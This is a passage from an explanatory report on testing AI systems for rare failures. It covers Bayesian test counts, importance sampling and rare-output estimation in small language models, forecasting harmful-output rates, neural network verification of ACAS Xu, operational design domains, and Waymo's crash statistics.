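This reaches 95% after about 830 clean tests, whereas the rule of three asks for 3,000.

The engineers' prior belief no longer reduces the number of tests they need if they want to show the same rate that they already believed in. If the target is one in 10,000, the conservative assumption is that a bad reader fails only slightly more often than that, so it passes the tests as often as the good one. The engineers remain 90% sure however many tests they run.

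The 90% is hard to justify. Littlewood found little evidence on how reliable software turns out to be when developers follow a given process, and a good process would indicate only the average result. He also points to a 1986 study by Henrion and Fischhoff, which found physicists overconfident about their own measurements. If the 90% should have been 50%, the engineers would need about 3,300 clean tests instead of 830, so a mistake about the starting belief can add more tests than the belief was supposed to save.

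### Looking where failures are likely

Testers can also spend their tests on the inputs most likely to cause trouble. Suppose that one cheque in 1,000 has a smudge, and that the reader misreads one in 100 of those and none of the others. The failure rate is one in 100,000, so random sampling would find one failure per 100,000 cheques. But testers who collected 10,000 smudged cheques would find about 100, and could divide the measured rate by 1,000 to get the rate for ordinary post. This is *importance sampling*. In general, testers draw inputs from a distribution $Q$ in which failures are common, and weight each one by how much rarer it is in the real distribution $D$:

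$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x)\text{ fails}]\right]$$

The method requires knowing how common each kind of input is in real use, and a $Q$ that includes every kind of input that makes the system fail. If the reader also fails on green ink and the smudged collection contains none, the estimate will leave out those failures.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the idea on small language models with one, two or four layers. For eight simple input distributions, such as random strings of Spanish word fragments, they estimated how often each model would choose a particular fragment as the most likely next one. They picked fragments with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured by running each model on 4.3 billion random inputs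 per distribution. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, in which random sampling would produce the chosen fragment less than once on average.

*Quadratic Logit Decomposition* estimates how rare failures are without searching for them. It records the model's internal activity just before the output, splits each record into two parts, and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into more than four billion artificial ones, and it works to the extent that the two parts are independent. In a comparison with importance sampling, both methods beat random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

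Wu and Hilton wanted a method that doesn't search for failures, because some failures are almost impossible to find. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can reverse. No search would find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested importance sampling on the same models and data and got less favourable results. They point out that Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because their scoring rule couldn't handle an estimate of zero. In a real test nobody knows the true probabilities. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest events. The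 method based on internal activity avoided zeros but estimated too high, most of all for the rarest events.

Parulekar and Liu proposed a method that breaks a rare event into more likely steps. An event with a probability of one in a million can be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the samples closest to the event and generates new ones near them. When overestimates and underestimates were weighted equally, its estimates were closer to the truth on average than those of older methods on the one-layer and four-layer models, and it roughly tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were weighted much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because it tended to overestimate, which a safety tester would usually prefer. The new method also made some severe underestimates, which Parulekar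 and Liu traced to the distribution they had assumed for the model's internal activity.

All of these results come from very small models and outputs of a single word fragment. Wu and Hilton say that the behaviours people worry about are more likely to involve long outputs or actions in the world. Parulekar and Liu mention 2026 work by Angell and colleagues that comes closer to these behaviours. It uses a deliberately unsafe version of a model to find harmful answers to a fixed question, then reweights them to estimate the risk for that question. Testers would still need to know which questions people will ask.

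### Extrapolating from near misses

When a test finds no failures, recording only that every case passed loses information. Some passes are closer to failure than others, and the closest ones can indicate what a larger test would find. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures that hadn't yet occurred. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, an AI developer.

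A language model may answer the same question differently each time. Jones and colleagues define a question's *elicitation probability* as the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to it. If the probability is 1%, a test that asks once will almost always see a safe answer, but the risk is there and testers can measure it by asking repeatedly. (For most experiments they calculated the probability of one specific harmful output directly, which is cheaper.)

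They then looked at how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of questions $n$ increases. For each probability $p$ they computed a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Results from the statistics of extreme values suggest that the score exceeded by only one question in $n$ should rise in a straight line against $\log n$:

$$\psi(n) \approx c + d \log n$$

The constants $c$ and $d$ come from the ten highest scores in the test. Extending the line from a test of 1,000 questions predicts how bad the worst question among 100,000 would be.

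Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on questions meant to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some misses were so large that the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. A developer can use them as a warning that a model with a clean test may fail at scale, but not to certify that it won't.

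The forecasts assume that test questions and deployment questions come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when this assumption fails, and they note that attackers may adapt their questions to the model. The largest deployment they simulated was at most a thousand times the size of the test, whereas real models receive billions of requests.

A bank could do the same by recording how close its cheque reader came to preferring a wrong amount on each cheque. If misreadings come from the same smudges and loops that cause the near misses, the trend among the closest calls helps predict them. But an amount written in an unfamiliar format may cause an error with no related near misses before it, so ten close calls over smudged sevens would not warn the bank about it.

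## When can a narrow system be checked completely instead of sampled?

Testing a sample of inputs can't rule out a small failure rate, no matter how many tests the system passes. For a few narrow systems, testers can avoid this problem by checking every input. For others, a computer can prove that no input in a stated range causes a particular failure.

### Checking every input

A tic-tac-toe board has nine squares, each empty or holding an X or an O. That allows at most $3^9 = 19{,}683$ positions, of which only 5,478 can occur in a game. A tester can run a tic-tac-toe program on all 5,478 and check that it never turns a won or drawn position into a lost one. If the program always gives the same answer to the same position, the result is certain. The tester needs no confidence level and no assumption that the tested positions come from the same distribution as those in real games, because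 the test covers every position that can occur.

Chess programmers have done something similar for the end of the game. An *endgame tablebase* lists every position with only a few pieces and its result under perfect play. Programmers build it backwards. They mark every checkmate, then every position from which a player can force one of those, and continue until they find no more. The remaining positions are draws. By 2005 tablebases covered every position with up to six pieces, and they now cover seven.

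There are about 424 trillion seven-piece positions and about 38 quadrillion eight-piece ones, roughly 90 times as many. A game starts with 32 pieces.

One small part of the cheque reader that can be checked completely is the routine that converts valid amounts into the bank's internal format. There are about 100 million possible amounts below a million dollars, so a computer testing a million a second could try them all in under two minutes. Nobody could test every possible cheque image, or even every input to a program that takes five 32-bit numbers, which has $2^{160}$ possible inputs.

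### Turning a property into a search

Formal verification checks a neural network's behavior on every input in a range by analyzing the network's equations instead of running it on examples. The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its developers stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes.

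Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the rule of three, that many encounters without a failure would put the failure rate below two in a million, but a dangerous input could still lie between the simulated ones. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out in *Reluplex* to rule out such inputs by proof.

Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The developers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

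Suppose that engineers want to check the rule "if the intruder is far away, do not order a sharp turn". They give a program called a solver three groups of constraints:

- the range of inputs that counts as "far away", such as a distance between 36,000 and 60,760 feet, with similar limits on the angles and speeds;
- the network's own equations, which connect the scores to the inputs;
- the *opposite* of the rule, that strong left has the lowest score.

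The solver then looks for five inputs that satisfy all the constraints. If it finds them, they describe a situation in which the network outputs a sharp turn, and engineers can confirm this by running the network on them. If it shows that no such inputs exist, the network never outputs strong left in the range. The engineers repeat the search for strong right.

### Why each unit splits the problem

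If a network only multiplied its inputs by constants and added them up, this search would be easy, because computers solve large systems of linear constraints quickly. But each ACAS Xu network also contains 300 *ReLU* units, each of which takes a number $z$ and returns $\max(0, z)$. A unit is "on" when $z$ is positive and "off" when $z$ is negative.

Katz and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a network that has one input and two such units:

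$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

They say its output always equals its input, but that is true only when $x$ isn't negative. For negative inputs, the output is $-x$.

Suppose that the rule is "if $x$ is between $-1$ and $0.5$, then $y$ is at most $0.5$". The solver looks for a $y$ above $0.5$, and has to consider each combination of on and off:

- With the first unit on and the second off, $y = x$, which never exceeds $0.5$ in this range.
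- With the first unit off and the second on, $y = -x$. The input $x = -0.8$ gives $y = 0.8$, which breaks the rule.
- Both units can be on, or both off, only at the boundary $x = 0$, where $y = 0$.

If the engineers narrow the range to between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, no combination contains a violation, so the solver has proved the rule. Each combination is easy to check because its equations are linear, but a network with $n$ ReLU units can have $2^n$ combinations, which is about $10^{90}$ for 300 units. Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every network.

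In practice a solver can skip most of the cases. If $x$ lies between $0.1$ and $0.5$, the first unit is always on and the second always off, so neither needs splitting. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' solver, works out such limits as it runs. They often found that once it had split about 10% of the units, the limits determined whether each of the others was on or off. Reluplex also delays splitting. It temporarily lets the number leaving a unit be inconsistent with the number entering it, repairs these inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a unit only after repairing it five times.

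### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on a single network and some on nearly all of them.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a distant and much slower intruder, the "clear" score stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 without an answer | 110 for the proofs |
| For the same intruder, "clear" is never the worst-scoring advice | 36 | 1 proof, 35 violations | 23 |
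| Never "clear" if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching | 42 | 42 proofs | 8 |
| Never "clear" if the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly | 42 | 42 proofs | 3 |
| "Strong right" if the intruder is near and coming from the left | 1 | Proof | 5 |
| "Clear" if the intruder is far away (two versions) | 1 each | 2 proofs | 50 and 6 |
| No strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer | – |
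| "Clear" or "weak left" if the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left" | 1 | Violation | 11 |
| "Strong left" for a nearby intruder, even after "weak right" | 1 | Proof | 28 |

In total, the searches produced 130 proofs and 36 violations, and five ran out of time. One of those five tested the rule closest to the engineers' example, that a large vertical separation never leads to a strong turn. Katz and colleagues attribute the timeout to the particular network and the size of the input range, which covered every direction and heading.

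The violation of the "weak left" property confirmed that the network did not always match the original table, as simulations had already suggested. The developers planned to retrain the network.

### How far the solvers reach in 2026

Solvers have improved greatly since then. Researchers compare them every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. The organisers ran the tools on cloud machines of equal cost, and each tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

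Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. In 2017, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per proof of the property in the table's first row. The competition found 139 properties that hold and 47 that don't, but the number of violations can't be compared with the 2017 count because it includes 15 combinations of property and network that Katz and colleagues left out. At these speeds, engineers who retrain a network can repeat every proof within six hours.

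The winning tool, called α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition. Its results on six sets of networks give an idea of what is possible:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Range covered | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Regions that engineers chose | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | All states within set limits | 12 of 12 |
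| Artificial two-input networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | The whole stated range | 32 of 32 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small changes to one image | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,300 | Small changes to one image | 36 of 45 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Small changes to one image | 18 of 18 |

The number of inputs and the size of the range seem to matter more than the number of parameters. The two-input networks are easy to check for their size, since many of their parameters are zero and their structure suits fast methods. Even so, solvers can check the whole input range of some systems with a handful of inputs. For image classifiers, they check only small regions around individual pictures, and proofs of this kind matter mainly for deliberate attacks. Solvers can also settle a problem by finding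 a violation instead of proving the property. In the traffic-sign tests, all 36 answers were violations, and no tool proved any of the 45 properties.

One of the harder sets of problems came from six image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. The winning tool settled 38 of its 60 problems. The set's creators deliberately included many problems that the same tool had failed to settle in earlier runs, so their original survey of 60,000 problems is more representative. About 5% of those ran past a limit of 1,000 seconds. The most accurate of the six networks classified 85% of ordinary test pictures correctly, but the tool could prove for only 60% that small changes to the picture would leave the answer correct.

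### What a proof leaves out

Katz and colleagues tested 36 networks against the rule that "clear" should never be the worst-scoring advice, and 35 broke it. This turned out to be acceptable because the rule itself was wrong. It didn't account for the networks strongly favouring a repeat of their previous advice, even when the intruder is distant.

A property can also cover much less than its description suggests. One is described as "For a far away intruder, the network advises clear of conflict." In the version with the 36,000-foot limit, the formal constraints include only intruders on one side of the aircraft, more than 40 degrees from its nose, whose heading is within about half a degree of exactly opposite. They apply to only one of the 45 networks. A proof covers only the cases that meet these constraints, so a reader who knows only the description will expect too much from it.

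The ACAS Xu proofs cover only the step from the network's five input numbers to its advice. If a faulty sensor reports that an intruder is 40,000 feet away when it is 4,000 feet away, the network will advise "clear", as proven, and the advice will be wrong. The proofs also don't cover what happens after the advice, when the aircraft turns, the intruder may turn too, and the network receives new numbers. Katz and colleagues left for future work whether following the advice prevents collisions.

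Some of the competition's control problems include the surroundings by building a model of them into the network. One set uses a small network trained to imitate a drone's motion. The proof applies to the imitation, so it holds for the drone only as far as the imitation is accurate.

Most solvers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the deployed network rounds at every step. A score that is slightly lower than another in exact arithmetic can therefore come out higher on a real processor. The solver Reluplex also rounded its own calculations, because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. It measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations when the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues say this doesn't guarantee a correct result.

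Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers checked every counterexample against the exact limits, using the same software to run the network each time. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on another system.

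The solver itself can make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once. A false counterexample is easy to catch by running the network on it, but a false proof is caught only if another tool finds a violation. On one set of image problems, the tool ACT reported proving all 200 properties, while the next best reported 123. The set's creators had already removed most of the pictures with known violations, and they warn that it may not expose faulty tools. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

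### Testing can refute "never" but not establish it

Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on automatic verification, argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) that engineers can validate neural networks only by testing them, because nobody can explain how they work. Testing can show that a defect exists but not that none does. Behavioural properties of AI can therefore "only be refuted", whereas verification can prove properties of traditional systems.

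Sifakis also objects to engineers' common assumption that a system that passes tests in the hardest situations will also handle easier ones. He reports that in simulation, AI drivers that handle a complex intersection can still fail at a simpler one.

His argument about testing is sound for a claim that something *never* happens, but enough random tests without a failure do support a claim about a rate. His premise that testing is the only option is too strong. Solvers have proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks that cover infinitely many inputs, even though nobody can explain those networks unit by unit.

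Sifakis's distinction between technical systems and systems that take in images or language better explains where proof is possible. In a technical system, such as a chess program or an autopilot, a mathematical rule over inputs and outputs defines the correct answer. Somebody has to interpret images and language. An engineer can define "far away" as a range of distances, but can't define "a picture of a cheque for 150 dollars" as limits on 10,000 pixels. The best available substitute is to take a picture that a clerk has already read and prove that small changes to it don't alter the system's answer.

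The competition's language problems have the same gap. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters sorts the lists into two classes. Solvers settled all 1,080 of these problems, proving 418 and finding violations in 662. The proofs cover the small network but not the language model that produces its input, and a violation may be a list of numbers that no real sentence would produce.

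## How is the region where a system may be trusted defined?

Engineers could give the Reluplex solver an input range in feet, angles and speeds. Systems that read images need a boundary written partly in words, which might specify the types of cheque and scanner, or the roads and amount of rain. The car industry calls such a description an *operational design domain* (ODD).

An operational design domain (ODD) is usually defined as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". The definition comes from J3016, the driving automation vocabulary published by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. The conditions can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. J3016 also uses the ODD to grade automation. A Level 3 system drives within its ODD but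 needs a person ready to take over, a Level 4 system can handle problems without one, and a Level 5 system has an ODD with no limits.

An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions in which a system's makers intended it to work, and they may not have achieved this. ISO 34503, the international standard for writing an ODD, does not keep the intention separate from the achievement. Its scope describes an ODD as the conditions within which a system is designed to function, but its introduction describes it as the conditions within which the system can drive safely (ISO, 2023). Testing has to show that the system can drive safely in the conditions it was designed for.

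A bank could write the operational design domain (ODD) for its cheque reader in one sentence: dollar cheques drawn on American banks, with the amount in figures, scanned on the bank's own machines. Anything else would go to a clerk.

### How ISO 34503 organises the attributes

The standard sorts operating conditions into three groups:

- *Scenery* is everything that stays in place. Connected Automated Driving's *New ISO standard for the safety of self-driving vehicles* (2023) gives roads, bridges and traffic lights as examples. A traffic light changes colour, but it doesn't move.
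- *Environmental conditions* are temperature, wind, rain, snow, particles in the air, light, and the quality of data connections.
- *Dynamic elements* are things that move, meaning other road users and the vehicle itself.

Each group has finer attributes. Those of the road include its type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface. An ODD can include a condition, exclude it, or allow it only in combination with another, such as rain only at a lower top speed. Under the standard, boundaries should also be objective, so "rain up to 5 millimetres an hour" is better than "light rain". ISO still lists the first edition, from August 2023, as the published version.

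ISO distinguishes the ODD from the *target operational domain*, which is the set of conditions the system will meet where its owners deploy it, and the *current operational domain*, which is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. If the deployment area gets snow in winter and the ODD excludes snow, the vehicle will sometimes be outside its ODD. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover every attribute or event in the target domain, so it requires a fallback for when the vehicle leaves its ODD.

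### One ODD, from the written limits to the roadside

*UN Regulation No. 157*, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), governs automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself on a motorway while its driver does something else. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h and to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions for lane changes, with effect from January 2023 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022).

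Suppose that a car maker writes an ODD for a system under the original limits. The figures for rain and light are invented.

| Group | Written limit | How the car could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Motorway with a central barrier, closed to pedestrians and cyclists | Map and satellite position |
| Scenery | No roadworks | Cameras and traffic messages |
| Environment | Rain up to 5 mm an hour | Sensor on the windscreen |
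| Environment | Daylight | Light sensor |
| Dynamic | Own speed up to 60 km/h | Wheel sensors |

An operational design domain (ODD) contains no events, so testers have to add them. Under ISO's method, they pick conditions from the ODD, choose a behaviour to test, and describe what the other road users do. This gives a scenario in words, such as "another car cuts in on a wet motorway". Testers then replace the words with ranges, such as a gap of 10 to 40 metres and rain of 0 to 5 mm an hour, and finally with single values they can run, such as 18 metres and 3 mm an hour.

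Testers also check the system at the boundary and beyond it. In rain of 8 mm an hour, the system should refuse to start, or hand over control if it is already driving. ISO considers cases beyond the boundary important because they show whether people can misuse the system in conditions it wasn't built for.

On the road, the car has to compare its current surroundings with the written limits. ISO 34503 does not set requirements for this monitoring. Speed is easy to measure, but roadworks are harder to detect because the car has to recognise them with the same cameras it uses for driving. Glare that hides a lane marking may also hide a warning cone.

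The check therefore has a failure rate of its own. Let $q$ be the share of inputs that fall outside the ODD, $m$ the share of those that the check misses, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ the system's failure rates inside and outside. If the fallback always works, the failure rate in use is

$$p_{\text{use}} = (1-q)\,p_{\text{in}} + q\,m\,p_{\text{out}}.$$

Suppose a cheque reader misreads one in 1,000 cheques inside its operational design domain (ODD) and half of those outside it, and that one cheque in 100 is outside, perhaps because it is in Canadian dollars. The reader then misreads about six cheques in 1,000. A filter that catches 90% of the cheques outside the ODD reduces this to about 1.5 in 1,000, which is still 50% above the rate the bank measured inside the ODD.

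When the lane-keeping system reaches a limit, it issues a *transition demand*, a request for the driver to take over. UNECE requires the car to switch off any film or email on its built-in screens at that moment. If the driver doesn't respond within ten seconds, the car carries out a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which in the simplest case means stopping in its lane with the hazard lights on.

During a ten-second handover at 60 km/h, a car covers 167 metres, and braking at 4 metres per second squared takes another 35. It therefore needs about 200 metres' warning of the end of the motorway, or about 520 metres' at 130 km/h. A map can supply that warning, but nothing on board can foresee a cloudburst half a kilometre away, so the car may spend the handover outside its ODD. Manufacturers therefore need a margin, which they can create by triggering the handover at 4 mm of rain instead of 5 or by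 testing the system in worse rain than they declare.

People in the UK have questioned whether a driver absorbed in a film can take over safely within ten seconds. Although the ODD covers only roads closed to pedestrians, the regulation also requires the system to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view, because a ban on walking on a motorway reduces the number of pedestrians there but doesn't eliminate them. Some accidents involving driverless cars have happened near such boundaries.

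Regulators now make the ODD part of the evidence for approval. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, describes a draft global regulation on automated driving that requires manufacturers to state the ODD and present a *safety case*, an organised argument that they have found the hazards and validated the system for its intended scope. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June. Not all the rules are in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of draft Regulation 185 on 30 July, and it will take effect unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months.

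### Ten attributes make nearly ten million combinations

If an ODD has ten attributes and testers divide each into five values, the number of combinations is

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625.$$

At one minute per test, running each combination once would take more than 18 years. Real ODDs have more than ten attributes.

Engineers often settle for *pairwise* coverage, in which every value of every attribute appears at least once with every value of every other attribute. Ten attributes with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, or 1,125 in total. A single test covers 45 of these because it fixes all ten attributes. At least 25 tests are necessary, since each test covers only one of a pair's 25 combinations, and in practice a few dozen are enough. The method suits ordinary software, where many faults depend on only one or two settings.

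Pairwise coverage can miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as a low sun, a wet road and faded lane markings. Ten attributes with five values each have 15,000 combinations of three values, and a single test covers 120, so forty tests cover at most 4,800, or 32%. The method also does not account for differences within a value. If "moderate rain" runs from 2 to 5 mm an hour, testers may try only 2 mm. It treats each test as a single set of conditions, so it does not cover sequences, such as a dry tunnel that opens into heavy spray.

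A pairwise test is also unsuited to estimating a failure rate, because it gives rare and common conditions similar weight. As with the bank's business and personal cheques, the measured rate depends on the mix of cases in the test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of software that tells cats from dogs and scores 94% or 86% depending on which animal is more common in the test set.

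### Attaching probabilities to the ODD

Wiesbrock proposes writing the frequencies into the ODD itself. He calls the result a *probabilistically extended ontology*. An ontology is a structured list of the things that can occur and their properties. His main example is a system that detects obstacles in front of a train.

The modeller first lists what can occur (tracks, signals, roads, stations, weather, vehicles) and divides each property into classes. For example, a track has three to seven sections, and each section has a class of length, a class of curvature and a direction. The classes divide the operational design domain (ODD) into cells, and every real situation falls into exactly one. Each cell is an *abstract test case*.

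The modeller then adds how often each class occurs. In the example, 10% of tracks are urban lines and 40% are freight lines, and left and right curves are equally likely. Some properties depend on each other, but writing out a probability for every combination would be impractical. The modeller instead states the separate frequencies and a simple rule for how the properties are related, such as "the faster the line, the gentler the curve". An algorithm works out the remaining probabilities and builds a *Bayesian network*, a series of choices in which earlier choices change the probabilities of later ones.

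Testers can draw test cases at random from the network. They make each abstract case concrete by picking exact values within its classes, then simulate it. If they already have test results, they can assign each to its cell and reweight it by the cell's frequency, which is importance sampling applied to an ODD. A cell with no tests remains a gap even after reweighting.

A modeller could keep dividing inputs into finer classes forever, for example by splitting cats into striped, spotted, black and grey. Under Wiesbrock's *uniformity hypothesis*, the modeller stops dividing a class once the system's failure rate is likely to be the same throughout it. A cheque reader's "blue ink" class needs splitting into light and dark only if the reader fails more often on one than the other.

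Wiesbrock admits that testers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources. One reason is that testers must see failures on both of two shades of ink to learn whether their failure rates differ. If the system fails on one cheque in 10,000, that takes tens of thousands of cheques per shade. The rule is therefore least useful where safety depends on rare failures. Wiesbrock still recommends making the model as fine as possible because, he argues, any approximation to the real frequencies is better than none. He cites his earlier experiments, in which rough statistical models did better than combinatorial ones.

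**When to stop testing.** Random draws from the model also satisfy the conditions of the formulas for failure rates, so testers can fix the size of the test in advance. Suppose that the requirement is a failure rate of at most $p_0$ and the makers expect a rate $p$ of half that. Let $\alpha$ be the permitted chance of rejecting a system that is as good as they expect, and $\beta$ the permitted chance of accepting one that fails at the rate $p_0$. The number of tests is then at least

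$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\,\sigma(p) + z_\beta\,\sigma(p_0)}{p_0 - p}\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma(r) = \sqrt{r(1-r)}$ is the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result at failure rate $r$, and $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ come from the normal distribution and equal 1.645 for a chance of 5%. With $p_0$ at one in 1,000 and both chances at 5%, testers need about 31,500 cases and accept the system if no more than about 22 fail. The rule of three asks for only 3,000, but it allows no failures, and a system that fails once in 2,000 would pass such a test only 22% of the time.

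The result holds for the real railway only as far as the model of the ODD is accurate. Wiesbrock's example covers a simplified part of a railway and doesn't account for drivers slowing down as they approach a crossing, so the simulated cars would arrive at the wrong speeds. The AI-LOK research project has used a rudimentary version to generate test cases for train obstacle detection, but a detailed trial on a real AI system and a comparison with conventional methods are still to come.

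### Aircraft and medical devices

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. The guidance separates the *operational domain* of the whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of the machine-learning component inside it. An ODD for a car often mixes the two. For a camera that finds runways, the operational domain might be "daylight approaches to paved runways". The ODD would include limits closer to what the component receives, such as the runway's angle, its size in the image and the brightness of the picture.

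EASA expects developers to show that their data are complete and representative with respect to the operational design domain (ODD). It also expects the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD's limits, in both range and distribution. Its guidance is not binding law, though in November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

Medical regulators define the boundary by a device's stated use, a practice older than machine learning. In the European Union, a device's *intended purpose* is the use that the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in advertising and in the clinical evaluation. The American term is *intended use*, and a device's *indications for use* specify the condition and the patients. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the sale of IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic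 eye disease. Its indications covered adults with diabetes who had not previously been diagnosed with the eye disease, and photographs from one model of camera, the Topcon NW400.

These limits work much like an ODD, but people enforce most of them. The software can reject a blurred photograph, but a nurse has to know that the patient is an adult and has never been diagnosed with the disease. American doctors may also lawfully use a device outside its indications when they judge it right for a patient. So $m$ in the earlier formula depends on how carefully a clinic reads the label, which the manufacturer can't test in a laboratory.

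### When errors follow features that nobody named

The main objection to operational design domains (ODDs) is that people write them in human categories, while a trained model's failures may depend on some other feature. A bank's ODD for a cheque reader might list currency, ink and scanner. Suppose the reader fails when the security pattern printed behind the amount has a certain spacing, which nobody thought to list. The affected cheques would be inside the ODD, the on-board check would pass them, and the failures would look random.

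In an example from Wiesbrock, a system may miss at most one in 100 million people on the tracks. It misses one in 10 billion light-skinned people but one in 50 million dark-skinned people, and if the two groups are equally common, it still meets the requirement on average. Wiesbrock solves this by adding skin colour to the ODD and testing each group separately against the same limit. This is the right solution, but it depends on somebody having thought of skin colour.

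Testers can sample a feature without naming it, which partly answers the objection. If the bank draws its test cheques at random from the real post, the troublesome pattern turns up as often as it does in use, so the measured failure rate accounts for it, though the test doesn't reveal the cause. This approach fails if testers instead generate their cases from the ODD, because a simulator varies only the features its makers put in. The objection is therefore more serious for Wiesbrock's method, which he recommends combining with simulation, than for a test on ordinary post.

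Developers can also hold conditions constant without knowing how they affect the system. The makers of IDx-DR allowed only one model of camera, which excluded differences in lenses, sensors and colour processing whether or not anyone knew which of them mattered. A bank does the same when it scans every cheque on its own machines. This is much easier with a narrow system than with a car, whose makers can choose its cameras but not the colour of other vehicles on the road.

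The third reply is to let the definition of the ODD grow while the system is in use. The draft global regulation that Sidley describes would require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in service, report safety-relevant events and use them to refine the list of hazards. If misreadings cluster on one bank's new cheques, engineers can exclude those cheques and retrain the reader. Like Drexler's updates, this suits errors that are frequent and do little harm, and it requires someone to notice what the failures have in common.

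EASA's call to monitor the distribution of inputs suggests a fourth answer, which is to compare each input with the training data without naming any feature. Software that does this might flag the new cheques on the day they arrive. But it measures whether an input is unusual, not whether the reader will get it wrong, so it could also send the clerks many cheques that have a new logo but would be read correctly.

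## What does the road record of driverless cars show?

Driverless taxis provide the largest public record of an AI system running inside a declared ODD, the set of conditions its makers designed it for. Most of the American record comes from Waymo, a sister company of Google. Its cars drive in mapped cities with nobody at the wheel, and a federal order requires it to report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

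Waymo's latest figures run to the end of June 2026. By then its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is about 200 times as far as Google's fleet had driven by 2015. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

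### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

To estimate the crash rate of human drivers, Waymo starts with state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of the miles people drove in the counties it serves. It then counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use, leaving out freeways.

It then counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so the national rate per million miles in 2022 was 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A taxi fleet's record counts each of its own cars that crashes, so comparing it with the first figure would make the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is.

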